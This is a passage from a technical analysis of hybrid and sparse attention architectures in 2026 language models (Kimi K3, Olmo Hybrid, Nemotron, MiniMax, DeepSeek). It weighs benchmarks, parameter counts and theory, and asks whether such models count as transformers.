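Moonshot chose the ratio by training smaller 16-layer models with equal amounts of computation and measuring their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one, so lower is better. The validation text was of a different kind from the training text, so it also tested how well each model handled unfamiliar material.

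| Linear layers per softmax layer | Softmax share of layers | Perplexity, training | Perplexity, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 50% | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 25% | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 6.25% | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Mixing linear and softmax attention layers worked better than softmax attention alone over a wide range of ratios. But with 15 linear layers per softmax layer, the model did worse on validation text than the softmax-only model.

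The model with equal numbers of linear and full attention layers came within 0.01 of the winning 3:1 model, but it would need twice as much cache, which counted against it more than its quality did. If we count by layers, half of the evenly mixed model's weights would count as transformer weights, compared with a quarter of the 3:1 model's. Cheaper memory, or customers who mostly send short texts, could lead a developer to choose the even mix even if researchers learned nothing new about attention.

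So far, developers of hybrid models have tended to use softmax attention in about a quarter of the layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the share at 25.9% in Kimi Linear and 25.8% in K3, and reports a median of one quarter across seven models from 2026. If a hybrid of this type led the field at the end of 2029, its softmax layers would fall short of even a simple majority under the layer count.

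The savings depend on the length of the text. Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less cache than the all-softmax model, as expected when three in four layers don't add to it. The two models take about the same time to read prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but Kimi Linear is 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* page reports a larger gain for writing, with each new token generated 6.3 times as fast at a million tokens of context. Part of that gain comes from the smaller cache, which lets the GPU process more texts at once.

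### What Moonshot built in 2026

K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) called it essentially a scaled-up production version of the earlier model. But the switch to mostly linear attention was abrupt for Moonshot's main product line. K3's predecessor K2, with about a trillion parameters, used softmax attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

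K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 softmax layers. They are arranged in 23 groups of three KDA layers followed by one softmax layer, with a final softmax layer after the last group. The softmax layers use MLA with an added gate, a set of trained weights that can reduce parts of the output. As in Kimi Linear, the softmax layers have no position encoding.

The first layer has an ordinary feed-forward part, and the other 92 have experts. In those layers, a trained matrix reduces the width of the token's vector from 7,168 to 3,584, the 16 chosen experts work at this smaller width, and another matrix restores the original width. This makes each expert smaller and reduces traffic between GPUs. The two shared experts, which run on every token, work at full width.

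Moonshot also changed how information travels from layer to layer. K3 keeps a separate summary for each block of 12 layers instead of passing on a single running sum, and every layer uses a softmax to set how much it takes from each summary. This method, Attention Residuals, compares layers instead of positions in the text, so the 69 linear attention layers remain linear.

Moonshot reports that K3 gained about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of training computation as K2 did. That figure includes the effects of all these changes and of better data and training recipes, so it doesn't measure the value of linear attention alone.

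The KDA layers reduce the memory K3 needs for long inputs. Codepointer calculated that each softmax layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so all 24 store 27,648 bytes per token. At K3's maximum length of 1,048,576 tokens, the cache takes up 29 GB, compared with 112 GB if all 93 layers used the same softmax attention. The KDA layers add a fixed 232 MB, so below about 2,900 tokens the hybrid needs more memory than an all-softmax version would.

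Linear layers shrink the cache by at most a factor of 93/24, or about 3.9, because the remaining layers still use softmax attention. MLA's compression saves far more, since ordinary attention with 96 heads would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, about 43 times as much as MLA does. A developer who wants a smaller cache can therefore get most of the benefit without giving up softmax attention, and the case for linear layers as a way to shrink the cache depends on how much more they save.

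### K3 against the closed leaders

At its release, K3 came close to the best proprietary models but did not match them overall. Moonshot AI placed K3 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. According to codepointer, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave K3 57.1 points on its general index, fourth among 580 models. Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, and the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 51.1.

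The individual scores in *Kimi K3* vary more than the overall ranking suggests.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR, reasoning over long inputs | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| SWE-Marathon, very long programming tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
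| CritPt, research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

K3 did well on long inputs and long tasks, where it should have struggled if linear attention had badly damaged its memory. Its lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon may be overstated, since Fable 5 fell back to another mode on 35% of those tasks. K3 lags most clearly on difficult science questions. Linear attention could contribute, because models reason at length before answering, but so could differences in computing power, data and later training. The comparison with closed models cannot separate these causes, and the matched experiments that can were run only on much smaller models.

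Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company trained K3 further to make it, using much more computation in the last phase of training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). On a computer-aided design test, it scored 92.7%, against 96.2% for Opus 5.5 and 95.9% for Astra, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

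With these scores, the K3 line remains close to the proprietary models on practical tasks, but the strongest general models are still proprietary. Anthropic also has a stronger line than Opus, since Fable 5 ranked above Opus 4.8 in July. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek had moved up the leaderboards since K3's release.

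### Qwen and other hybrids

Alibaba made a similar choice a month before Kimi Linear appeared. Its 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet. The later Qwen3.6-27B combines Gated DeltaNet with softmax attention in the same 3:1 ratio that Moonshot chose.

Alibaba has kept working on the design. In April 2026 the Qwen team published software that speeds up Gated DeltaNet, and in August it published a technical report on the architecture of Qwen3.8-Next. *FlashQLA* (2026), which covers running Gated DeltaNet across several chips, cites both. So the newest Qwen models probably still rely on linear layers.

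Siems and colleagues also list recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that use KDA. Since several competing companies have adopted linear layers of the same family, K3 is less likely to be a one-off experiment, and a future leader could have such layers even if Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind.

### Counting the weights of K3

Moonshot publishes the dimensions of K3's layers, so anyone can work out where its weights are. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers. Two of them widen or transform the input in parallel, one acting as a gate on the other, and the third returns the result to its original width. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the total is

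3 × 3,584 × 3,072 × 896 × 92 ≈ 2.72 trillion

According to the configuration in *Kimi K3*, the attention heads in each layer have a combined width of 96 × 128 = 12,288. A KDA layer has five matrices of 7,168 × 12,288, which are used for queries, keys, values, an output gate and combining the heads. Smaller matrices for the retention rates and write strengths bring the total to about 444 million attention weights per layer. A softmax layer has only two matrices of the large size, for the gate and for combining the heads, because compression makes the query, key and value matrices much smaller. It has about 232 million attention weights, roughly half as many as a KDA layer.

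| Part of K3 | Weights, in billions | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 97.9% |
| Shared experts, routers and width changes | 17.5 | 0.6% |
| Linear attention in 69 layers | 30.6 | 1.1% |
| Softmax attention in 24 layers | 5.6 | 0.2% |
| First feed-forward part, token tables and image encoder | 3.5 | 0.1% |
| Total | 2,779.9 | 100% |

The sum agrees with the 2.78 trillion parameters in the technical report, as summarized in *Kimi K3*. The count of active parameters also agrees with the report's figure of 104.2 billion. It includes sixteen routed experts per layer, the parts that run on every token, and one of the two token tables. Attention makes up about a third of the active parameters, so a sizable error in the attention estimate would have caused a noticeable mismatch in this second total.

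On the component count, K3 is 0.2% transformer, or 1.3% if linear attention is included. On the layer count, it is 26% transformer, because the 24 softmax layers and their experts hold about 720 billion weights. On the whole-model count, it is 100% transformer if K3 is a transformer at all. That figure includes the image encoder because the encoder is also a transformer and learned through next-token prediction.

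If Moonshot had used softmax attention in all 93 layers, K3 would have about 15 billion fewer parameters, a difference of 0.5%, and its experts would be the same in number, shape and function. But the layer count would rise from 26% to 100%, because it classifies two trillion expert weights by the kind of attention next to them. This is a serious objection to the layer count as a measure of what a model's parameters are. The layer count is still a reasonable measure of how much of the network works as the 2017 paper proposed.

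### Whether K3 is a transformer

If K3 were the leading system, the evidence that is usually missing for resolving ThanhDo's market would be available. K3's weights are public, its parameter count is known, and it learned by next-token prediction. The only dispute would be over whether it is "based primarily on transformers."

The case for Yes is that K3 keeps the transformer's basic structure, with an attention part and a feed-forward part in every layer and nearly all the weights in the feed-forward parts. The weak result with 15 linear layers per softmax layer also indicates that linear layers alone can't do everything softmax attention does. NVIDIA's catalogue lists K3 as a transformer.

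The case for No is that Moonshot replaced softmax attention in most layers with a recurrent memory, the kind of mechanism the transformer originally displaced. It also replaced the running sum between layers and dropped position encoding. *Kimi K3* describes a "Mixture-of-Experts model" in its abstract, which doesn't use the word "transformer". That would matter under rules that fall back on the developer's own label.

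The question seems more likely to resolve Yes, because people usually classify a network by its overall architecture, and by that standard K3 is an unusual transformer. But someone who reads "primarily" as a majority of layers could reasonably answer No, because only 24 of K3's 93 layers would count. K3.1 Pro would raise the same dispute, since further training changes a network's weights but not its architecture.

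## Olmo Hybrid and Nemotron 3: what replacing attention gains and loses

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a longer matched comparison than Moonshot's from 2025. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. They trained a hybrid on nearly 6 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Moonshot used, to match a transformer that Ai2 had already built. The chipmaker Nvidia keeps even less softmax attention than Moonshot and fills the other layers with a different token mixer, the state-space layer.

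### From control theory to Mamba

Control engineers describe a system, such as an aircraft in flight, by a set of numbers that change continuously in response to inputs. For a single number h and an input x, the equation can be as simple as

dh/dt = −a·h + b·x

Without input, h fades at a rate set by a. Text arrives in separate tokens, so a state-space layer needs a rule for jumping from one token to the next. If each token lasts for a time Δ, the rule is approximately

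hₜ = e^(−aΔ) hₜ₋₁ + Δ·b·xₜ

The first state-space layers used the same a, b and Δ for every token, so a comma faded the memory as much as a name did. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, uses the current token to compute Δ, b and the numbers that read out the memory. If a is 1, a token with a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old memory and adds little, while a token with a Δ of 3 keeps 5% and adds much more. The layer can therefore learn to ignore filler and to clear its memory when the subject changes.

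Nvidia uses Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba with one fading rate per head. Mamba-2's memory is a matrix, as in linear attention, and b, x and the readout numbers serve as the key, value and query. It has no delta rule, so it can't correct one stored value without fading everything else in that head.

*Mamba-3* (2026) made three changes to Mamba-2. First, it uses a more accurate update between tokens, called exponential-trapezoidal, which combines the inputs at the start and end of each step, so every write draws on the previous token as well as the current one. Second, its memory holds complex numbers, which can rotate as well as fade. If a certain token always rotates the memory by 180 degrees, the layer can tell whether that token has appeared an odd or even number of times. Mamba-2 can't rotate its memory this way because it only multiplies it by positive numbers. Third, the layer can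 write several inputs into the same memory at once, which does more arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches. This multi-input version models text better and remains competitive with Mamba-2 in inference efficiency, but takes longer to train.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Softmax attention makes up 8% of the layers in Nvidia's Nemotron-H, by the count of Merrill and colleagues, and 15% in its successor, Nemotron 3 Nano. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaced the ordinary feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H with mixtures of experts, which gave the model 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. The larger Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and accepts up to a million tokens, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on Super. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scales the same architecture to 550 billion parameters,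 55 billion of them active. Nvidia still used Mamba-transformer hybrids for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) in October.

The design is meant to increase speed, since only the few attention layers need a growing cache. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that these models produce more tokens per second than transformers of similar size that also use mixture-of-experts layers. Merrill and colleagues tested two of the smaller models, before instruction tuning, alongside Alibaba's transformer Qwen3.

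| | Nemotron-H 8B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, in 10²³ operations | 7.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.8 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| HumanEval, programming | 60.1 | 77.1 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 44.4 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| RULER at 8,000 tokens | 82.0 | 95.2 | 94.1 |
| RULER at 32,000 tokens | not tested | 90.3 | 90.1 |

Nano matched or beat the transformer on these tests with less than a third of the training computation. Its experts probably explain most of that difference, since Qwen3 8B runs all its weights on every token. The training data also differed. But Nano scored only 4.6 on the harder MATH test, compared with 52.0 for Qwen3. That score is hard to reconcile with its GSM8K result, and may reflect the format of its answers more than its ability.

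The layer-count rule doesn't cover experts that have their own layers, as in the Nemotron models. Every layer in K3 contains both a token mixer and experts, but Nvidia treats Mamba-2, attention and experts as separate layers. On a literal reading, only attention's own weights count toward softmax attention. Those weights are among Nano's 3.2 billion active parameters, so they make up at most 10% of the total. If the experts are instead divided between Mamba-2 and attention according to how many layers each has, attention's share is about 15%. Neither figure is near a majority. Nvidia's label for the design, "hybrid Mamba-Transformer", doesn't settle the whole-model count either.

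### The Olmo Hybrid experiment

Ai2's transformer, Olmo 3 7B, already saves computation by limiting softmax attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three of every four layers. The fourth attends to the whole text. Merrill and colleagues replaced the windowed layers with Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear layer, and kept the others, so their experiment compares linear layers with windowed attention, not full attention. Counted by layers, the swap lowers the transformer share from 100% to about 25%.

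Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart share nearly the same data and training recipe. A Gated DeltaNet layer has slightly more parameters than an attention layer, so Olmo Hybrid uses 30 heads instead of 32 to compensate. It still has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion. Each Gated DeltaNet layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, while a windowed attention layer with eight key-value heads needs 16 MiB.

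The hybrid reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table gives scores after mid-training, a shorter second phase of training on selected data.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
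| Other questions, multiple choice | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP, programming | 17.8 | 17.7 |

On RULER at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. More than half of that difference comes from a change in how the hybrid handles positions. When both models handled positions the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and was three points behind the transformer at 4,000.

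To see whether the advantage would last at larger sizes, Merrill and colleagues trained small models of each kind, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, which was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. That looks small, but the exponent magnifies it. For the last term to stay the same, D can shrink by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8. Their full projection, with the exponents free, has the hybrid needing 1.3 times fewer tokens at a billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The second figure is a long way outside the tested range, and their interval for the difference in loss at 10²² operations still includes zero.

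The small models also bear on Nvidia's choice of Mamba-2. At a billion parameters, the 3:1 hybrid with Gated DeltaNet needed 0.669 bits to predict each byte of the test answers (lower is better), the transformer 0.682 and a hybrid with Mamba-2 0.698. Gated DeltaNet hybrids with softmax attention in half or an eighth of their layers scored 0.674 and 0.675. A model with Gated DeltaNet in every layer scored 0.677, still better than the transformer. So the type of linear layer mattered more in these tests than how much attention remained.

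### After pre-training

The advantage shrank when Ai2 turned the base models into assistants. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (55.2 against 57.6). In the final versions, which answer without reasoning at length, the hybrid scored 10.2 on AIME against 20.4 for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues reused training data prepared for Olmo 3 and expect that data better suited to the hybrid would help.

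Software was another problem. For outputs of 4,000 tokens, the hybrid generated about 3,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs, against about 2,200 for Olmo 3. But a standard optimization introduced small rounding errors that added up as the linear layers updated their memory, and scores dropped sharply. With that optimization off, the hybrid generated only about 1,500 tokens per second. Storing the memory at higher precision seemed to fix the errors, so the problem comes from immature software and is probably temporary, but a company that switches still has to deal with it. The Chinese developer MiniMax released a model with mostly linear attention and then went back to softmax attention.

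Local windows also remain a serious alternative to linear layers. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) compared models of 376 million to a billion parameters that combined full attention with one or the other. After training only on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, the models with windows did better on longer texts, but after further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the models with linear layers did better. Google's Gemma 4 combines full attention with windows, which makes it entirely transformer by the layer count. A developer's choice between two efficient layers of similar quality could therefore change the transformer share from 100% to 25%.

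### Exact recall

A hybrid's advantage depends on the kind of token, which an average loss doesn't show. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared the two 7B models token by token on articles, books, scientific papers and code. The hybrid's loss was lower by about 0.04 on nouns, verbs and other words that carry meaning, and by about 0.02 on words like "the" and "of". On text that repeats an earlier passage word for word, the lead shrank to almost zero as the repeated run got longer. The lead was also close to zero on closing brackets, which attention can match to their opening ones on its own.

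Ai2 then ran a similar test on three models with a billion parameters each. The model without attention did worse than both the transformer and the hybrid on repeated tokens, but better than the transformer on new words that carry meaning.

A model with a fixed-size memory must lose some information when a text is long enough. Suppose the model reads a list of n random bits and then has to recall one of them. It learns which one only after reading the list, so its memory has to hold the whole list. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, and there are 2^n possible lists. If m is smaller than n, at least two lists leave the memory in the same state. When the model has to recall a bit on which those lists differ, it gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong for one of them.

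This limit is high in practice. A Mamba-2 layer in Nemotron 3 Nano has 64 heads, each holding 64 × 128 numbers, for a total of 524,288. At 16 bits per number, that is 8.4 million bits. Nvidia's tokenizer distinguishes about 131,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and a single layer could in principle hold nearly half a million tokens.

Real models fail well before the theoretical limit. Falcon Mamba, a 7B model without attention, had about as many training tokens as Olmo Hybrid. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, it scored 68.2 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000, while Nemotron 3 Nano scored 85.9 at 64,000. They also trained small models to recall one bit from a list. The model with only Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing gives 50%. The hybrid made no mistakes. Overlapping keys are one cause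 of these failures, as in K3's linear layers. Another is that a linear layer has to discard information before the question arrives. Larger memories and better update rules could therefore improve recall a great deal before it nears the theoretical limit.

### What hybrids can and cannot compute

Softmax attention also has a weakness. For example, a short program might use five variables to store positions in a long list of bits, swap the variables' values many times, and then return the bit at the position now stored in the first variable. To predict the output, a model has to follow the swaps in order and then look up one entry.

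Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid with a fixed number of layers can solve this task at any length. Gated DeltaNet layers follow the swaps, and an attention layer does the lookup. Following the swaps requires a version of the delta rule that can subtract up to twice what the memory returns for a key. Subtracting it once erases that part of the memory, while subtracting it twice reverses its sign. With the key (1, −1)/√2, subtracting twice turns (x, y) into (y, x). A purely recurrent model can't solve the task because it can't do the lookup, and a transformer can't because it can't follow the swaps.

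The negative result for transformers assumes that two classes of parallel computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which was a conjecture when the paper appeared. The proof also uses idealized attention, lets numerical precision grow only with the logarithm of the input length, and requires the model to answer in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies models that do write out intermediate steps, and its lower bounds need no such conjecture.

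It is unclear whether this extra power explains the faster learning. Without the sign reversal, the small hybrid was much worse at following swaps, but it predicted ordinary text just as well, at 0.667 bits per byte against 0.669 with it.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding linear layers can't always make up for having fewer softmax attention layers. The proof uses a chain of L lookups, in which each result determines where to look next. A transformer with L + 1 softmax layers can solve this task efficiently, but a hybrid with only L − 1 softmax layers can't, even if 2^(3L²) linear layers follow each of them. The theorem covers every token mixer that works as a recurrence with a fixed-size memory, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

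However, the theorem applies only to extremely small models. The number of heads, times the length of each head's vectors, times the bits per number, must be no more than n^(2^(−4L−2)), where n is the length of the text and L is the number of lookups. For two lookups, the exponent is 1/1,024. A text of a million tokens gives a limit of 1.01, which no working model can meet. Even a product of 2 would require a text whose length has 309 digits. The theorem also compares a model with L + 1 softmax layers to a hybrid with L − 1, so adding two softmax layers to the hybrid could make up the difference. And it applies to a single pass, whereas current models reason in writing before they answer. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say its practical implications need testing.

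### Whether some softmax attention has to stay

Experiments on trained hybrids are more informative about current models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied how Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2, look up a word in a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood". In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer first becomes available at a particular softmax layer. The three linear layers just before it determine which pair that layer reads.

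Zeng and colleagues showed this by copying the output of those linear layers at the last position from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another. The model then answered the first prompt's question 97–99% of the time. When they switched off the same layers, the softmax layer's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later softmax layers made up for this in the 9B model, but in the smallest Granite model accuracy fell to zero. They also replaced these layers in Granite with the corresponding ones from Qwen, and the combined model found the right word more than 90% of the time, even though neither model's weights were retrained.

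So the linear layers construct the query, and softmax attention does the lookup. This result comes from a very simple task and from models that had both kinds of layer throughout training. A model trained without softmax attention might learn to do the task differently.

The counting argument doesn't show that softmax attention is necessary either. It implies that exact recall from texts of unlimited length needs a store that grows with the text. Softmax attention over a KV cache is the most proven way to read such a store, but a model could also use a tool to search the original document and reread the relevant part.

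Still, every large hybrid described so far keeps some softmax layers, and the attention-free models did badly at recall, so a leading system with no softmax layers by the end of 2029 looks unlikely. But few such layers have to stay. The Granite models that Zeng and colleagues studied have four out of 40. The need for some softmax attention supports calling these hybrids transformers under the whole-model count, but it gives no reason to expect softmax attention in most of their layers.

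### Converting a finished transformer

A developer can convert a trained transformer into a hybrid instead of training one from scratch. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted models from Alibaba and Meta. They replaced most of the softmax attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and reused the trained query, key, value and output matrices.

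1. The new layers learn to reproduce the internal outputs of the original model, while the feed-forward weights stay frozen. This takes 100 million tokens.
2. The whole model learns to match the original's probabilities for the next token. This takes 600 million tokens.

Together, that is about 0.01% of what Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Choosing which softmax layers to keep takes more. Li and colleagues first converted every layer, then restored one softmax layer at a time, trained the model briefly, and measured how much closer it came to the original. They kept the softmax layers that helped most. The table gives their scores on RULER.

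| Original model | All softmax | One third softmax | One quarter softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.4 | 69.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 91.1 | 85.8 |

The larger model lost much less, 8.6 points at one quarter and 3.4 at one third. On short commonsense questions, 3-billion-parameter models with a single softmax layer did almost as well as the originals. But, as Li and colleagues point out, linear attention saves very little on texts that short. A conversion can also seem to lose almost nothing if the developer tests it only on short questions.

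Choosing the layers has since come to require much less compute. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer an adjustable mix of softmax and linear attention and optimizes all the mixes together on artificial recall tasks. This step took 20 million tokens. The paper puts the earlier method at 20 billion, though Li and colleagues had estimated 5–6 billion for their own method. Some of the same researchers followed with *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests complete hybrids during the search and adapts their weights at the same time. For models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the search takes between 0.7 and 3.6 GPU hours, not counting the training before and after it. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, so interest in conversion extends to companies that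 run very large models.

These experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, and the leading systems are far larger. If the loss from conversion keeps shrinking as models grow, a company could train its best model as a transformer and convert it in the final months before release. The share of its layers that use softmax attention would drop from 100% to perhaps 25%, even though nearly all of its weights came from a transformer. ThanhDo's rule on distillation would settle whether the model counts as a transformer only if the company removed all softmax attention.

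## MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V4 and SubQ: keeping attention and cutting its cost

Developers can also keep softmax attention but reduce the computation it needs. Sparse attention does this by having each token attend to only selected earlier tokens. In January 2025, the Chinese developer MiniMax released a large model that replaced most of its softmax attention with linear attention. It returned to full attention that October and previewed a sparse design in May 2026. DeepSeek has used sparse attention since September 2025, and the American start-up Subquadratic has built its whole business on it.

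### MiniMax's return to full attention

*MiniMax-01* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes MiniMax's first large hybrid, which combined softmax attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025) kept this design. The next model, M2, has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active, and uses full attention in all 62 layers, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

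Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the reversal in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* MiniMax's first hybrid did as well as full attention on the tests developers relied on at the time, such as MMLU, MATH and LongBench. But at a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines facts from several places. The team devised its own tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. However, it didn't know whether those tests would predict the performance of a still larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody was testing for. Finding out would have been expensive, because experiments on harder tasks need much more computation to give a clear result.

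The software for linear attention was also immature. Sun named three unsolved problems:

- **Low precision.** Developers save memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. Linear attention is far more sensitive to the resulting rounding errors than full attention, as Ai2 later found with Olmo Hybrid. M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
- **Prefix caching.** Many requests begin with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. The server can reuse a KV cache up to any token, but it can reuse a linear layer's memory only from points at which it saved a copy.
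- **Speculative decoding.** A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model rejects a guess, a softmax layer can simply delete that token's keys and values. A linear layer has already mixed the token into its memory, so it has to go back to an earlier copy.

Sun thought all three could be solved. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, and Sun expected its benefits to grow as texts get longer and GPU progress slows.

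MiniMax also tried to convert a model with full attention to local windows through further training, but the converted model performed worse as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to some attention heads learning early in pre-training to look up distant tokens, which later training can hardly change.

In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected to the many readers who took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed, because MiniMax had not said so. Later hybrids support the objection. Kimi K3 has 12 times as many parameters as M2 and beat two leading closed models at reasoning over long inputs, which is close to the task on which MiniMax's hybrid did poorly. K3's linear layers are also better than the Lightning Attention layers in MiniMax's hybrid, which have no delta rule and can't correct an outdated value. Nobody has published a matched comparison at K3's size, so its linear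 layers may still have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

MiniMax has since moved away from full attention again. In May 2026 it previewed MiniMax Sparse Attention, which VentureBeat linked to the upcoming M3 model. According to the company's figures in *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), for a text of a million tokens the new method reads the prompt 9.7 times as fast and writes 15.6 times as fast.

### How DeepSeek selects tokens

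In a long text, most attention weights are close to zero, so a layer could skip most tokens and lose little. The difficulty is to know which ones to skip before computing their weights. Longformer and BigBird used mostly fixed patterns, which can miss an important token in an unexpected place. DeepSeek instead trains a small additional component, called the lightning indexer, to choose tokens by their content. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it computes the score

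Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

Like attention, the indexer compares queries with keys, but it has only a few heads, numbered j, and runs at low precision. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and wₜⱼ is the weight of head j for the current token. If two heads have weights 0.5 and 2 and dot products 3 and −1, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 1.5.

The layer applies ordinary softmax attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which make up 1.6% of a 128,000-token text.

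DeepSeek did not train a new model for this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added the indexer to a finished one, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus.

1. The indexer learned to imitate the existing attention while all other weights stayed frozen. Its target was the sum of the attention weights over all heads. This took 2.1 billion tokens.
2. The model began to read only the selected tokens, and all its weights adapted to this over another 944 billion tokens.

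The first step may explain why this conversion worked when MiniMax's windows did not. A window prevents the heads that look up distant tokens from reaching them, whereas the indexer learns from those heads which tokens to select.

The converted model performed about as well as the original on short and long texts. Chatbot Arena users, who vote between anonymous answers, rated the two almost equally. On AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long inputs, the converted model scored four points higher. But it had trained on nearly a trillion more tokens, which could hide a small loss from sparse attention.

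*DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* reports that the 685-billion-parameter model processes inputs of more than 7,000 tokens two to three times as fast as before. The experiments that converted softmax layers to linear ones used models with at most 8 billion parameters. For very large models, converting a trained transformer to sparse attention is therefore better tested than converting it to linear attention.

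### What is still quadratic

Each token now attends to at most 2,048 others, so the computation for attention itself grows in proportion to the length of the text. But for each token, the indexer still scores every earlier one, so its computation quadruples when the text doubles in length. Each score takes little computation, but in a long enough text the indexer uses more than attention does.

In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues estimate that the indexer needs as much computation as the attention at about 52,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much at 128,000 and 16 times as much at a million. They work for Subquadratic, which competes with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek also reports that the indexer's computation grows quadratically. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing one layer's selection in other layers, which would reduce the indexer's computation by a constant factor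 but leave it quadratic.

Sparse selection doesn't shrink the KV cache either. Any earlier token might be selected later, so the software has to keep them all.

### Compressing the past in V4

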